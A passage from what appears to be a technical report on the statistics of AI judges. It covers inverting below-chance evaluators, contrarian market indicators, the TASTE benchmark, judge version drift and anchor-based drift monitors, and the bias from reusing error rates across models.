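Accuracy reliably shows whether J is negative when the judge picks the better of two answers and the better one comes first half the time. J is then twice the accuracy minus 1, so it is negative when accuracy is below 50%.

The sign of J is also uncertain when there are few labels. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, a J near zero has a standard error of about 0.07, so a negative J is unlikely to be due to chance only if it is below roughly −0.14. Mistral Large's interval for J on the biology questions extended below zero, so its judgments there could be slightly worse than chance.

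A developer who only wants an average doesn't have to decide whether to reverse the judge's verdicts. Suppose a judge passes 30% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, so its specificity is 0.4 and J is −0.3. If 60% of the answers are right, its pass rate is 42%. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives (0.42 + 0.4 − 1)/(−0.3) = 0.60, the true share, because dividing by a negative J already makes the reversal.

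### Errors that are systematic but not reversed

An evaluator can consistently disagree with people even when its judgments are far from the opposite of theirs. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) studied a numerical score for "flat bands", a feature of a material's electronic structure that can lead to unusual magnetism or superconductivity. Ten experts each compared the same 200 pairs of structures. Excluding ties, the majority of experts agreed with the score on 83% of pairs.

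The experts tended to depart from the score in the same cases. In 44 of the 45 pairs of experts, the two disagreed with each other less often than they would have if each had followed the score and made independent mistakes. One reason is that the score counts a band only if it stays close to a particular energy over at least half of the sampled path, while the experts also valued shorter flat stretches.

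Reversing this score would cut its agreement with the experts from 83% to 17%. Okabe and colleagues instead trained a model on the experts' choices and used it to steer a program that generates crystal structures. A blinded rater preferred the steered structures to unsteered ones in 65% of comparisons.

Reversing only some of a judge's verdicts can sometimes make it more accurate. Suppose a judge picks the better answer in 80% of pairs of similar length, but in only 40% of pairs where one answer is more than twice as long as the other. If these uneven pairs make up a fifth of the total, the judge is right 72% of the time. Reversing every verdict would lower its accuracy to 28%, while reversing only the verdicts on uneven pairs would raise it to 76%.

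The gain is four points, and it depends on the 40% being real. A developer needs almost 200 labeled pairs of the uneven kind for an 80% chance of telling 40% from 50%. Someone who searches dozens of kinds of item for one the judge does badly on will probably find one by luck.

### More than two options

Rejecting a source's choice leaves one candidate when there are two options, but three when there are four. If a source picks the right one of four options only 10% of the time, a random guess among the other three is right 30% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing without the source. Even if the source were never right, avoiding its choice would raise accuracy only from 25% to 33% with four options, and from 10% to 11% with ten.

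Such a source is more useful if its mistakes have a pattern. If it usually answers B when the truth is C, a developer can learn to read B as C. This has little to do with taking the opposite of an answer, and it requires labels for each combination of answer and truth, as does the table of error rates for judges with several grades.

The natural way to invert scores on a scale from 1 to 5 is to subtract each one from 6. This reverses the order of every pair of items, so it helps only if the judge's order is mostly backwards. It would ruin the scores of a judge that is merely too harsh, or one that scores poor answers too high and good ones too low but still ranks them correctly.

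Advice is even harder to invert. The opposite of "buy this stock" could be to avoid it, bet on its price falling, or buy a competitor's stock. These can have very different results.

### Letting the labels choose the sign

Many methods fitted to labeled items automatically invert a judge's scores if they tend to fall as human scores rise. Suppose the items that a judge scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have average human scores of 4, 3.5, 3, 2.5 and 2. Fitting a straight line gives 4.5 − 0.5 × score, which recovers all five averages. Logistic regression can also have a negative slope, and the weight λ in PPI++ becomes negative when J does.

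Other methods rule this out. Isotonic regression's output can't go down as the judge's score goes up, so the best it can do with these data is to give every item a 3. Quantile matching keeps the reversed order, and averages with equal weights can't invert a judge. Dawid and Skene's method starts from the majority verdict, so if most judges tend to give the opposite of the right answer, it treats them as accurate and the good judges as wrong.

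Banning negative weights is often sensible when there are few labels. In the earlier example of two equally good judges with highly correlated errors, a fit to 30 labels would give a particular judge a negative weight about one time in ten. If a developer has good reason to think that a judge is at least slightly informative, the ban prevents these mistakes and does little harm. But if the judge really is reversed, the ban means its scores are ignored instead of used.

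A negative weight in a combination also doesn't show that the judge is reversed. Take two unbiased judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.8. The better one has an error variance of 1 and the worse one has an error variance of 4, so the covariance is 1.6. Bates and Granger's formula gives the worse judge a weight of

(1 − 1.6)/(4 + 1 − 3.2) = −0.33

and the better judge a weight of 1.33. The negative weight makes sense because the worse judge exaggerates an error that both of them share. When it scores an item higher than the better judge does, both scores are probably too high, so the formula lowers the result. This reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.8. But the worse judge's scores still rise with quality, and a developer who later used that judge alone with its sign reversed would have the items in the wrong order.

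### Investor surveys as contrary indicators

Contrarian investors have long bet against prevailing opinion about the stock market. They argue that when most people are optimistic, those people have already bought stocks and pushed prices too high, so later returns will be low. If they are right, one could forecast returns by reversing the result of a survey of investors' optimism, usually called sentiment.

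Some evidence supports doing the opposite of what a source says. *Investor Sentiment and Stock Returns* (Fisher and Statman, 2000) compared Wall Street strategists, newsletter writers and individual investors. In each group, higher optimism was followed by lower stock returns, though the relationship was statistically significant only for the strategists and the individual investors. The strategists' sentiment was unrelated to that of the other two groups, so one shared mood does not explain the result.

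*Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (Greenwood and Shleifer, 2013) draws on six surveys of investors, finance chiefs and newsletters from 1963 to 2011. Results from most of the surveys rose and fell together. Investors also put more money into stock funds when they reported more optimism, which suggests that they meant their answers. Their expectations mostly followed recent prices. A 20% rise in the market over the previous year raised the return that Gallup respondents expected by about two percentage points.

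The most extreme Gallup readings came shortly before the market turned. Greenwood and Shleifer converted the answers into percentages and found that investors expected a return of 14.3% in January 2000, two months before the dot-com boom peaked, and 3.9% in February 2009, a month before the market reached its low in the financial crisis.

Two findings in this paper can look like support for inversion. One compares the surveys with "expected returns" that economists calculate from models. For example, many models imply that future returns are high when dividends are high relative to stock prices. The Gallup measure had a correlation of −0.33 with this dividend ratio, so investors tended to be optimistic when the models implied low returns. This shows that the two forecasts disagreed, but not which one was right.

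The other finding, about the returns investors actually got, is weaker. For each extra percentage point of return that Gallup respondents expected, the market's return over the next 12 months, in excess of a safe investment, was about two points lower (a coefficient of −1.99). If the respondents had been right on average, the coefficient would have been 1. Greenwood and Shleifer reject that value with a p-value of 0.04, which implies a standard error of about 1.5 and puts the estimate only about 1.4 standard errors below zero. So the survey was a poor forecast if taken at face value, but it is much less certain that its opposite was a good one.

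The relationship was stronger over 36 months. But the Gallup data start in 1996, so they contain only about five separate three-year periods, and two market crashes account for much of what happened in them. Part of the surveys' forecasting power came from the dividend ratio, so an investor who already looks at how expensive stocks are would learn less from inverting the surveys.

The idea has done worse in futures markets, where traders bet on the future prices of goods and financial assets. Across 28 such US markets, a survey-based sentiment index predicted returns only occasionally and weakly. When it did predict them, prices tended to keep moving in the same direction instead of reversing, so betting against the surveyed opinion was the wrong strategy.

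### Why a contrary signal can fade

The American Association of Individual Investors (AAII) asks its members every week whether the stock market will rise, fall or stay level over the next six months. LeCompte's *AAII Investor Sentiment as a Stock Market Indicator* compared the share of optimists minus the share of pessimists with the return of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over the following 26 weeks. From July 1987 to July 2025, the correlation was −0.11, so sentiment explained about 1% of the variation in returns. The correlation was −0.22 in the first half of that period and −0.01 in the second.

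Chance could explain the whole decline. Each half contains almost 1,000 weekly readings, but the 26-week periods overlap heavily, and only 38 fit into each half without overlapping. The number of independent observations is between those two figures. If it is 100 per half, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.10, and the difference between the correlations is about 1.5 times its own standard error. Two halves with the same true correlation would differ by at least that much about one time in seven.

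Selection makes the early figure look better than it was. Suppose analysts test 20 worthless indicators with 100 independent observations each. The most negative of the 20 correlations will be about −0.19 on average, close to the AAII survey's −0.22. If people then write about that indicator and ignore the other 19, readers see an impressive record that disappears in new data. LeCompte's website lists 309 articles on market indicators. If each had tested one worthless indicator, about eight would have shown a statistically significant negative correlation.

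A contrary signal that really worked could also fade because people trade on it. If contrarians sell whenever individual investors are optimistic, prices drop immediately, and the low returns that would have followed mostly disappear. Fisher and Statman's article appeared in March 2000, six years before the midpoint of LeCompte's data, so traders had time to react. But an indicator that had worked only by chance would also have stopped working in the second half of the data, and the correlations are too imprecise to separate the two explanations.

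AI judges don't have this last problem in the same form, because reversing a judge's verdict on an answer doesn't change whether the answer is right. But chance and selection affect AI judges just as much.

Even the early correlation of −0.22 would not have justified betting on a fall whenever investors were optimistic. Suppose half-year returns average 4% with a standard deviation of 11%. When optimism is one standard deviation above average, the forecast is 4% − 0.22 × 11%, or about 1.6%, so the market is still more likely to rise than fall. An investor might hold fewer stocks than usual, but someone who bet against the market would lose money on average.

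### The Inverse Cramer fund

Jim Cramer recommends stocks on the American television channel CNBC, and people on social media often joke about doing the opposite of what he advises. In March 2023, the fund company Tuttle Capital Management launched one fund that followed his recommendations and another, the Inverse Cramer Tracker ETF, that bet against them.

Neither fund attracted much money. The fund that followed Cramer closed after about six months. The inverse fund closed in early 2024, having lost roughly 15% while the S&P 500 rose by more than 20%.

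This doesn't show that Cramer picks stocks well. A picker can do worse than the market and still make money, and a direct bet against those picks then loses money. If the market returns 10% and the picks return 6%, the picker has lagged by four points, but someone who bet on the picks falling loses 6% plus the cost of borrowing the shares.

To profit from the lag, an investor would have to buy the whole market while betting against the picks, which would earn 10% − 6% = 4% before costs. This trade depends only on whether the picks do worse than average, so it reverses only the picker's judgment about individual stocks. Betting against the picks alone also reverses the assumption that stocks in general will rise, which is usually right.

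One year of a fund's results is also very weak evidence in either direction. If the gap between the fund's picks and the market varies by ten percentage points from year to year, you would need about 50 years of results to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lag of four points.

### Models at and below chance on TASTE

Reversing an AI judge's answers looks more promising when the judge scores below 50% on a two-way choice, because the opposite answer is well defined and a random guess is right half the time. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers prefer. Several models scored below 50% on it.

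Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten AI safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers for each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and gave the two proposals scores at least two points apart. That researcher's preference is the reference label.

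The filtering was necessary because the researchers' initial preferences matched other researchers' only 53% of the time. For the final 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues estimate 77% agreement, using the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. Agreement was 83% in the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

The 19 models tested scored between about 41% and 60%. If the 92 pairs were independent, a guessing model's score would have a standard error of 5.2 points, so scores from about 40% to 60% would be consistent with guessing. The true range is somewhat wider because the pairs use only 50 different proposals, some of which appear in as many as ten pairs.

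Flipping 19 coins would have produced almost the same results. If each coin were flipped once for each of 92 pairs, the lowest score would be about 40% on average and the highest about 60%. Picking the lowest-scoring model from this list and reversing its judgments would repeat the mistake of picking the worst of 20 market indicators.

There is some evidence that Claude Fable 5's top score was more than luck. Its accuracy rose from 48% at the low reasoning setting to 60% at the high one, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version where it scored each proposal separately. These results also show that a score just under 50% is little reason to invert a model's answers. A developer who did so after testing Fable 5 at the low setting would have had 40% accuracy at the high one.

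Inverting Fable 5's answers might seem justified for one group of pairs, the 18 in which both proposals answered the same research question. Fable 5 was right 60% of the time overall and 69% of the time on the other 74 pairs, which implies that it got only about 4 of these 18 right. Random guessing would do that badly or worse less than 2% of the time.

Baig and colleagues have a plausible explanation. The researchers and the models both had instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but the models' written reasons suggest that they often did so anyway. When the question was removed from the prompt, the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Removing the question is a better remedy than reversing the verdicts, because it removes the cause of the error. Reversing them would also favour proposals that answer the question badly, which the researchers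 hadn't asked for either.

Reversing a model's answers can't correct another common error, which is favouring a proposal because of its position. If a model favours whichever proposal comes first, its reversed answers would favour whichever comes second. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and the models with the largest changes tended to score worst.

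Newer models could easily score below 50% too. If three models have no ability at this task, the probability that at least one scores below 50% is more than 80%. A developer who looks for a model with below-chance accuracy, in order to invert its answers, will therefore usually find one even if no model's judgment is reversed.

A low score on TASTE also wouldn't show that a model's research judgment is reversed in general, because other benchmarks test other parts of that judgment. One of them, *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), measures how efficiently models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a separate coding agent carries out the experiments. The score depends on measured results instead of researchers' preferences. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra now has the highest TasteVal score, but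 adds that the benchmark has critics and that leaked information may have helped the model.

TasteVal and TASTE measure different abilities, so a model could be good at running a research project and still disagree with safety researchers about which projects are worth starting. But if a model that led TasteVal scored below 50% on TASTE, a developer should want strong evidence before assuming that reversing its judgments of proposals would make them more accurate.

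Getting that evidence would take a lot of researchers' time. If a model's true accuracy is 45%, it takes about 780 independent pairs for an 80% chance of showing that it is below 50%. The schedule that Baig and colleagues describe implies that their researchers spent about 90 hours scoring and discussing proposals to produce 92 pairs. At that rate, 780 pairs would take about 760 hours. The resulting inverted judge would agree with the reference labels 55% of the time, compared with 77% for another researcher.

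## How long a measured bias stays the same

A correction for a judge's bias works only as long as the judge keeps making the same errors. Suppose a developer has measured a judge's sensitivity as 0.9 and its specificity as 0.7, and then the provider replaces the model with a more lenient one whose rates are 0.95 and 0.5. A system that is right 60% of the time now gets a pass rate of 77%. Applying the Rogan-Gladen formula with the old rates gives an estimate of 78%, so the system seems to have improved by 18 points even though it hasn't changed.

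A measured bias can go out of date when the developer switches to a new version of the judge, when the service that runs the judge changes without notice, or when the judge stays the same but the items it scores change.

Ordinary noise can look like a change in the judge. *Pinned and Still Unstable* re-ran four judges ten times each, with the model version fixed and the randomness setting at zero. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5–10%. A 5% difference between Monday's verdicts and Friday's would therefore be a strong sign of change in Haiku but not in Sonnet.

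### Three version changes and 348 proposals

Zhang and Yang tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. They preregistered their analyses and used 348 research proposals from SoundnessBench's source pool. The judges were old and new versions of three open models, so the researchers could keep exact copies. They set aside 48 proposals as anchors, of which 12 were sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary.

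In the table, shifts are in standard deviations of the scores. Separation is the distance between the average scores of sound and flawed anchors, also in standard deviations.

| Version change | Shift on anchors | Shift on other proposals | Separation, old and new | Top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88, 3.17 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.00, 3.92 | 39% |
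| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73, 0.24 | 59% |

Two of the three new versions were more lenient, so the assumption doesn't hold in general. Gemma's small average shift on the other proposals could be due to chance, but the new Gemma was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third.

The new Gemma was also the best of the six judges, with scores that correlated at 0.59 with human reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the others. An old correction can therefore become useless after an upgrade even when the upgrade improves the judge.

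The new Mistral's average shift means little because it gave 93% of proposals the same score. Changing the randomness setting made no difference, but rewording the instructions without changing their meaning restored part of the spread in its scores.

The 59% figure for Mistral exaggerates the effect of the new version. When Zhang and Yang ran every judge a second time, the old Mistral changed 38% of its own top 30%. After subtracting the average change between runs of the same version, they attribute 12 points of the turnover to the new version for Qwen, 14 for Mistral and 35 for Gemma, whose version change reordered the proposals most. Mistral's total turnover in this second comparison works out to about 34%. It probably differs from the 59% because nearly all of the new Mistral's scores are tied, so its top 30% depends mostly on how the software breaks ties.

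An earlier audit, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), also found no robust gain in judging accuracy across successive releases of the MiniMax models.

### Whether shared facts close the gap

Two versions might score a proposal differently because one has more information about the proposal's subject. If so, giving both the same facts should bring their scores closer. Zhang and Yang had a third model extract short factual statements from each proposal, such as which datasets it would use, and gave both versions those statements.

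They also ran a placebo test, using statements about the research area that revealed nothing about the proposal. One placebo statement was that reinforcement learning trains agents to make sequences of decisions. The test covered 80 proposals for Qwen and 48 for Gemma, and the table shows how far apart the old and new versions were.

| Information given to both versions | Gap for Qwen | Gap for Gemma |
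|---|---|---|
| Grading instructions only | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Facts about the proposal | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Placebo facts | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The real facts reduced the gap by about 0.06 standard deviations on average, which is compatible with no effect. The placebos reduced it more, so any effect the facts had probably came from the extra text and not its content. Without the placebos, the researchers might have attributed the small reduction for Qwen to shared knowledge.

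These facts covered only about 5% of the flaws that human reviewers had identified, so the test doesn't show what expert notes on the flaws themselves would do. Zhang and Yang also tried model-written lists of defects, which covered 29% of the flaws. The lists seemed to help in an exploratory analysis of Qwen and Gemma, but a registered replication on Mistral found no effect.

The new version of Qwen was also less swayed by criticism that didn't apply. Lists of criticisms of a different proposal lowered its scores for sound proposals by 0.30 points, compared with 0.95 for the old version.

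### Translating old scores into new ones

A developer who switches judges can calibrate the new one from scratch against reference labels. It is cheaper to have both the old and new judges score a few anchor items and fit a map from the old scores to the new ones, which would keep past results comparable.

Zhang and Yang fitted a straight line to 24 anchors and required it to remove at least two thirds of the average gap on other proposals. The line failed this requirement for both models they tested. For Qwen, it turned a gap of 0.18 standard deviations into one of 0.20 in the opposite direction. For Gemma, it increased the gap from 0.06 to 0.74. The old Gemma had given every anchor between 6 and 8 points, so the anchors contained almost no information about how to translate lower scores.

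Anchors work better when they resemble the items being scored. With 40 randomly chosen proposals as anchors, the line typically removed 76% of Qwen's average gap. For Gemma, it removed only 25% even with 80 proposals, as expected for a judge that becomes stricter on weak work and more lenient on strong work.

The map hardly helped with single proposals. Even a line fitted to the whole pool cut the standard deviation of the gap between old and new scores by less than 8%, from 1.14 to 1.06 for Qwen and from 1.33 to 1.29 for Gemma.

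The spread had different causes in the two models. When the researchers measured each proposal's gap again, the two measurements correlated at 0.81 for Gemma but only 0.25 for Qwen. Most of Qwen's spread was therefore noise, which averaging repeated runs would reduce but no map from old scores could remove. Gemma's spread was mostly a stable change in how it scored particular proposals, so the developer would have to score those proposals again.

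### An audit before switching

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls, in which the old and new judges repeatedly score a set of anchors from the current task. The developer then asks three questions in order.

1. Has the scale collapsed? If more than half of the new scores have the same value, or the separation between sound and flawed anchors is below 0.30, the developer should not use the new judge.
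2. Has the order changed by more than noise? If the two versions' rankings agree less than repeated runs of either version do, the developer should rescore the old items or keep the old judge.
3. Do the versions disagree on which items pass in more than 10% of cases? If the order is intact, the developer should recalibrate.

The researchers set these thresholds after seeing much of their data, so they tested the thresholds on two new pairs of models. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and DeepSeek's larger V4 model was 0.42 more lenient than its smaller one. Neither scale had collapsed, and the audit's recommendation in both cases was to recalibrate.

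This advice was tested for the GPT pair on 220 more proposals. The two versions gave different pass/fail verdicts on 33% of them, compared with 12.5% of the anchors, so the audit had correctly detected a problem but underestimated its size. Recalibration reduced the disagreement to 19%.

These tests used only the collapse and pass-mark thresholds. The GPT pair would also have needed rescoring under the ranking rule, because its rankings agreed less across versions than within either version. The same was true of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. A rule under which recalibration fails every time is of little use, so developers need to decide how much extra reordering they can accept.

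The audit also has to use the kind of item the judge will score. The new Mistral model that failed on research proposals could still separate correct code from faulty code, though it scored both much more leniently than its predecessor did.

A smaller check may be enough to detect a shift, though perhaps not to diagnose it. Sunkavalli found that all five version changes in the essay audit altered severity, by up to 133 points out of 1,000, and that rescoring 20 essays would have caught four of the five.

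### Changes in the service around a judge

A judge's scores can change even when the developer hasn't chosen a new version. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) measured how compressing a language model affects its answers to prompts that contain stereotypes. Two judges, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Sonnet 5, labeled each answer, and one possible label was for endorsing the stereotype.

In November 2026, Ferrara had both judges rescore 150 answers a day after the first scoring. Half of these answers originally had the "endorse" label. Gemini dropped the label from 24 of those 75 answers and didn't add it to any of the others. Claude dropped none and added seven. Noise alone is unlikely to explain why all 24 of Gemini's changes went in the same direction.

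The likely cause was that the command-line program through which Ferrara used Gemini had updated itself between the two rounds. Afterwards, it added about 520 tokens of its own text before each prompt. Fixing the model's name and the grading prompt would not have prevented this change.

On later rescoring, the share of endorsements fell from 12.5% to 8.5% in one set of answers but rose from 18.9% to 20.4% in another, so no constant shift would have corrected the labels. Ferrara instead used a fixed version of the program, relied mainly on Claude, and rescored the affected comparisons in one day. Scoring both sides of a comparison together is an easy precaution, because a change in the service then affects both.

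Providers can also withdraw a judge. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the essay study. Nobody can score new anchors with a judge after it is withdrawn, so a developer should score anchors while the judge is still available and keep the results.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

Companies often use a judge to monitor a deployed chatbot. If the average score drops, either the chatbot has become worse or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a monitor that distinguishes these causes. A cheap judge scores every answer, a stronger and more expensive judge scores a sample, and an alarm goes off when quality appears to fall. Li adds a second alarm based on an anchor set.

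1. Before monitoring starts, the developer collects 200 answers with human labels, has the strong judge score them, and records the average gap between its scores and the labels.
2. After every fifth new answer, the current strong judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor.
3. The monitor compares the new gap with the original average and updates a running measure of evidence that the judge has changed.
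4. If this evidence crosses a threshold, the anchor alarm goes off. The monitor blames the judge if this happens before the quality alarm or within 300 answers after it. Otherwise, it blames the chatbot.

The chatbot never produces new versions of the anchor answers, so a change in the chatbot can't affect the anchor scores.

The evidence works like the winnings of a gambler who bets that the judge has changed. The gambler starts with 1 and, after each anchor, multiplies the total by

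1 + λ × (original average gap − new gap).

Here λ is the size of the bet, which can depend only on earlier results. The gap is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the judge matches the human label. This version is a bet that the judge has become stricter, and a second version with the sign reversed is a bet that it has become more lenient.

Suppose the average gap is 0.5 and the judge then becomes stricter by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average gap falls to 0.45, so with λ = 1 the total grows by about 5% per anchor. Without noise, the total reaches 100 after about 95 anchors, or 475 new answers.

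If the judge hasn't changed, every bet is fair and the total has no tendency to grow. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 implies that the total then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, even if the developer checks it after every anchor. Five grading criteria and two directions make ten such totals, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%.

Ordinary significance tests don't have this property. When Li applied one at the 5% level after each new anchor score, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the simulated streams in which nothing changed.

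Li simulated 60 streams of 1,200 answers for each condition, with any change occurring after answer 300. The two judge changes were a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash and a stricter grading prompt.

| What changed | Correct result | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No alarm | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Judge version | Judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
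| Judge prompt | Judge | 57 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Judge prompt and system | Judge | 53 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| System only | System | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |

On the chatbot data, the monitor took a median of about 500 answers to detect the version change. This setup cost roughly 64% as much as having the strong judge score everything. A cheaper setup, with 50 anchors and one rescoring per 20 answers, caught the version change in only 4 of 60 streams. In another test of the cheaper setup, with a larger artificial shift, the monitor wrongly attributed 48 of 60 changes in the judge to the chatbot.

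The guarantee limits how often the monitor attributes a change in the chatbot to the judge, but it doesn't limit the opposite error. If a stricter judge sets off the quality alarm long before the anchors show the change, the monitor wrongly reports a change in the chatbot. When both have changed, it reports only the change in the judge, so the developer has to recalibrate and check the chatbot again.

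The 10% limit also requires an accurate baseline. Real judges vary between runs, so a baseline from a single run will be slightly off, and a monitor that runs long enough could flag that error as a change. Averaging several runs to set the baseline reduces this risk.

The monitor measures only the average gap, which is a more serious weakness for anyone correcting scores. In the version change Li studied, the average correctness score on the chatbot data moved by just 0.008, yet only 70% of answers kept the same score.

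Such a change can make a correction wrong without setting off the alarm. Suppose 60% of the anchors are right, and the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and its specificity from 0.7 to 0.55. The pass rate on the anchors is 66% both before and after. But a system that is right 20% of the time now gets a pass rate of 52% instead of 42%, and the old correction turns this into an estimate of 37%. Tracking the pass rates of right and wrong anchors separately would reveal the problem.

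Li also notes that the monitor has little power to detect a change in the judge that affects only one topic, such as programming, because the anchors are pooled across topics. Li adds that the human labels can become outdated if the standard for a good answer changes.

### The same judge on different items

A fixed anchor set can't detect a change in the items being judged, because its own items stay the same. But a judge's error rates depend on the items it scores. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 16 judges on an easier and a harder benchmark. Swapping the order of two answers changed 7.7% of Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts on the easier benchmark and 25.3% on the harder one. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent on the harder benchmark, so the direction of the change isn't predictable.

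*PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) studied judges scoring streams of 500 turns from customer-service conversations on a five-point scale. The mix of good and bad turns changed abruptly after turn 214. The judge models stayed the same, but software periodically rewrote their prompts to match recent human scores.

Tuning to recent items made some judges worse when the items changed. GPT-5.4 nano, tuned with a method that rewrote only the grading rubric, had an average error of 0.37 points just before the shift, 58% less than with its original prompt. Just after the shift, its error was 0.66 points, 12% more than with the original prompt. By the end of the stream, after two more updates, its error had fallen to 0.52 points. All 12 tested combinations of judge and method ended up better than the original prompt, but most didn't regain their earlier advantage.

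Updating the prompt when recent errors were high usually worked better than updating it on a schedule. The most responsive setting reduced the same method's error over the whole stream from 0.53 to 0.47. But Kleinkop and colleagues gave the software a human score immediately after every turn, which few companies could afford.

A more realistic approach is to label a small sample regularly. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix does this for judges that check short explanations of why it recommends a show. During tests, the judges assessed hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, and people rated about 300 new ones. A drop in agreement between the judges and people leads to retuning, which a human has to approve.

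A sample of 300 ratings reveals only large changes in how well a judge catches bad work. If one explanation in ten is bad, the sample includes about 30 bad ones, and a specificity of 0.7 has a standard error of about eight percentage points. Pooling a month of ratings halves the standard error, but it then takes longer to notice a change.

### Drift in human raters

Human raters also drift, and educational measurement has long treated this as a standard rater effect, alongside severity and halo. In Sunkavalli's audit, one change of judge version moved the scores of Portuguese essays by 13% of the scale, while the gap between the two trained raters of the English essays was at most 1%. But a gap between two raters doesn't show how far one rater's standards move over months.

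Less experienced raters can shift within a single session, as Wang and Pananjady's online workers did when they rated the same circles twice.

If human raters' standards drift independently, the changes partly cancel out when their scores are averaged. If ten raters' standards each shift by a random amount with a standard deviation of five points, the shift in their average has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. The changes don't cancel out if all the raters shift in the same direction, for example after new training. Averaging also doesn't help when a new version of an AI judge is five points stricter, because every score shifts by the full five points.

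Developers can also check human raters with anchors, by mixing previously labeled items into their work. But unlike an AI judge that starts fresh with each call, a person may remember the item and repeat the earlier score.

Drift in the raters can also look like drift in the judge. If this year's raters are stricter than last year's, an unchanged judge will seem more lenient than before when the developer compares it with their labels. To check whether the raters changed, the developer can ask the current raters to relabel some of the old anchors without showing them the original labels.

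## Whether a correction carries over to other models and tasks

Human labels cost far more than judge scores, so a developer who has measured a judge's error rates on one chatbot will want to reuse them for the next. Lee and colleagues state that this reuse assumes the judge is as likely to pass a right answer in the calibration set as in the set being scored, and likewise for a wrong answer. These probabilities can't depend on who wrote the answer or in what style. If this holds, the Rogan-Gladen correction works even when the new chatbot is right much more or less often than the old one.

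Self-preference and length bias both break the assumption that a judge's error rates stay the same across chatbots. Suppose a judge passes 90% of right answers, 50% of long wrong answers and 10% of short wrong answers. If half of the old chatbot's wrong answers are long, the judge's specificity on that chatbot is 0.7. If 80% of the new chatbot's wrong answers are long, the judge's specificity on the new one is 0.58. A new chatbot that is right 60% of the time then gets a pass rate of 70.8%, and correcting that with the old chatbot's error rates gives an estimate of 68%.

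Lee and colleagues suggest measuring error rates separately for short and long answers, correcting each group, and averaging the results. In this example, that would give the right answer of 60%. But the method helps only with features the developer has thought to measure, and splitting the labels leaves fewer for each group.

### Borrowed error rates in a comparison

Reuse is riskiest when a developer compares two models and has labels for only one of them. Suppose the labels come from model B, and the developer uses B's error rates to correct the pass rates of both. B's estimate is then sound, but Fiedler shows that with plenty of data the estimate for model A is off by

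bias = (θ × ΔJ − Δt) / J.

Here θ is A's true accuracy, ΔJ is the judge's J on model A minus its J on model B, and Δt is the same difference in specificity. The J in the denominator is measured on B. The numerator is the gap between A's actual pass rate and the pass rate expected from B's error rates. Dividing by J magnifies this gap, and the comparison between A and B is off by the full resulting error.

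In the earlier example, the judge fails 70% of a better system's wrong answers but only 50% of those from a weaker system in its own model family. The better system is right 70% of the time and the weaker one 60%. Both ΔJ and Δt are −0.2, so the weaker system's corrected estimate is too high by (−0.12 + 0.2)/0.6, or 13 points. The raw pass rates are 74% for the weaker system and 72% for the better one. Correction increases the weaker system's lead from two points to more than three, although it is really ten points behind. If the specificities were 0.3 for the better system and 0.1 for the weaker one, the numerator would still be 0.08, but J would be 0.2 and the error would be 40 points.

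A shared correction can't repair a wrong order. The specificity cancels when one corrected rate is subtracted from the other, which leaves

corrected gap = raw gap / J.

If the estimated J is positive, the corrected gap has the same sign as the raw gap and is larger. Switching to PPI++ doesn't avoid the problem. Fiedler proves that when PPI++ has only another model's labels, its estimate is unbiased only if its weight λ is 1/J, which makes it the same as the Rogan-Gladen correction.

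Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with ΔJ and its confidence interval, before using the same correction for several models. The formula shows that ΔJ isn't enough by itself. If the judge is more lenient towards model A, with a sensitivity of 1.0 instead of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6 instead of 0.7, ΔJ is zero but the shared correction still leaves A's estimate 17 points too high. Developers should compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

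### Gemma and Qwen on MMLU-Pro

Fiedler first simulated two models whose true accuracies differed by five points. When the judge's J was 0.3 on one model and 0.6 on the other, the shared correction was more biased than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. PPI++ with separate labels for each model kept its coverage close to 95%.

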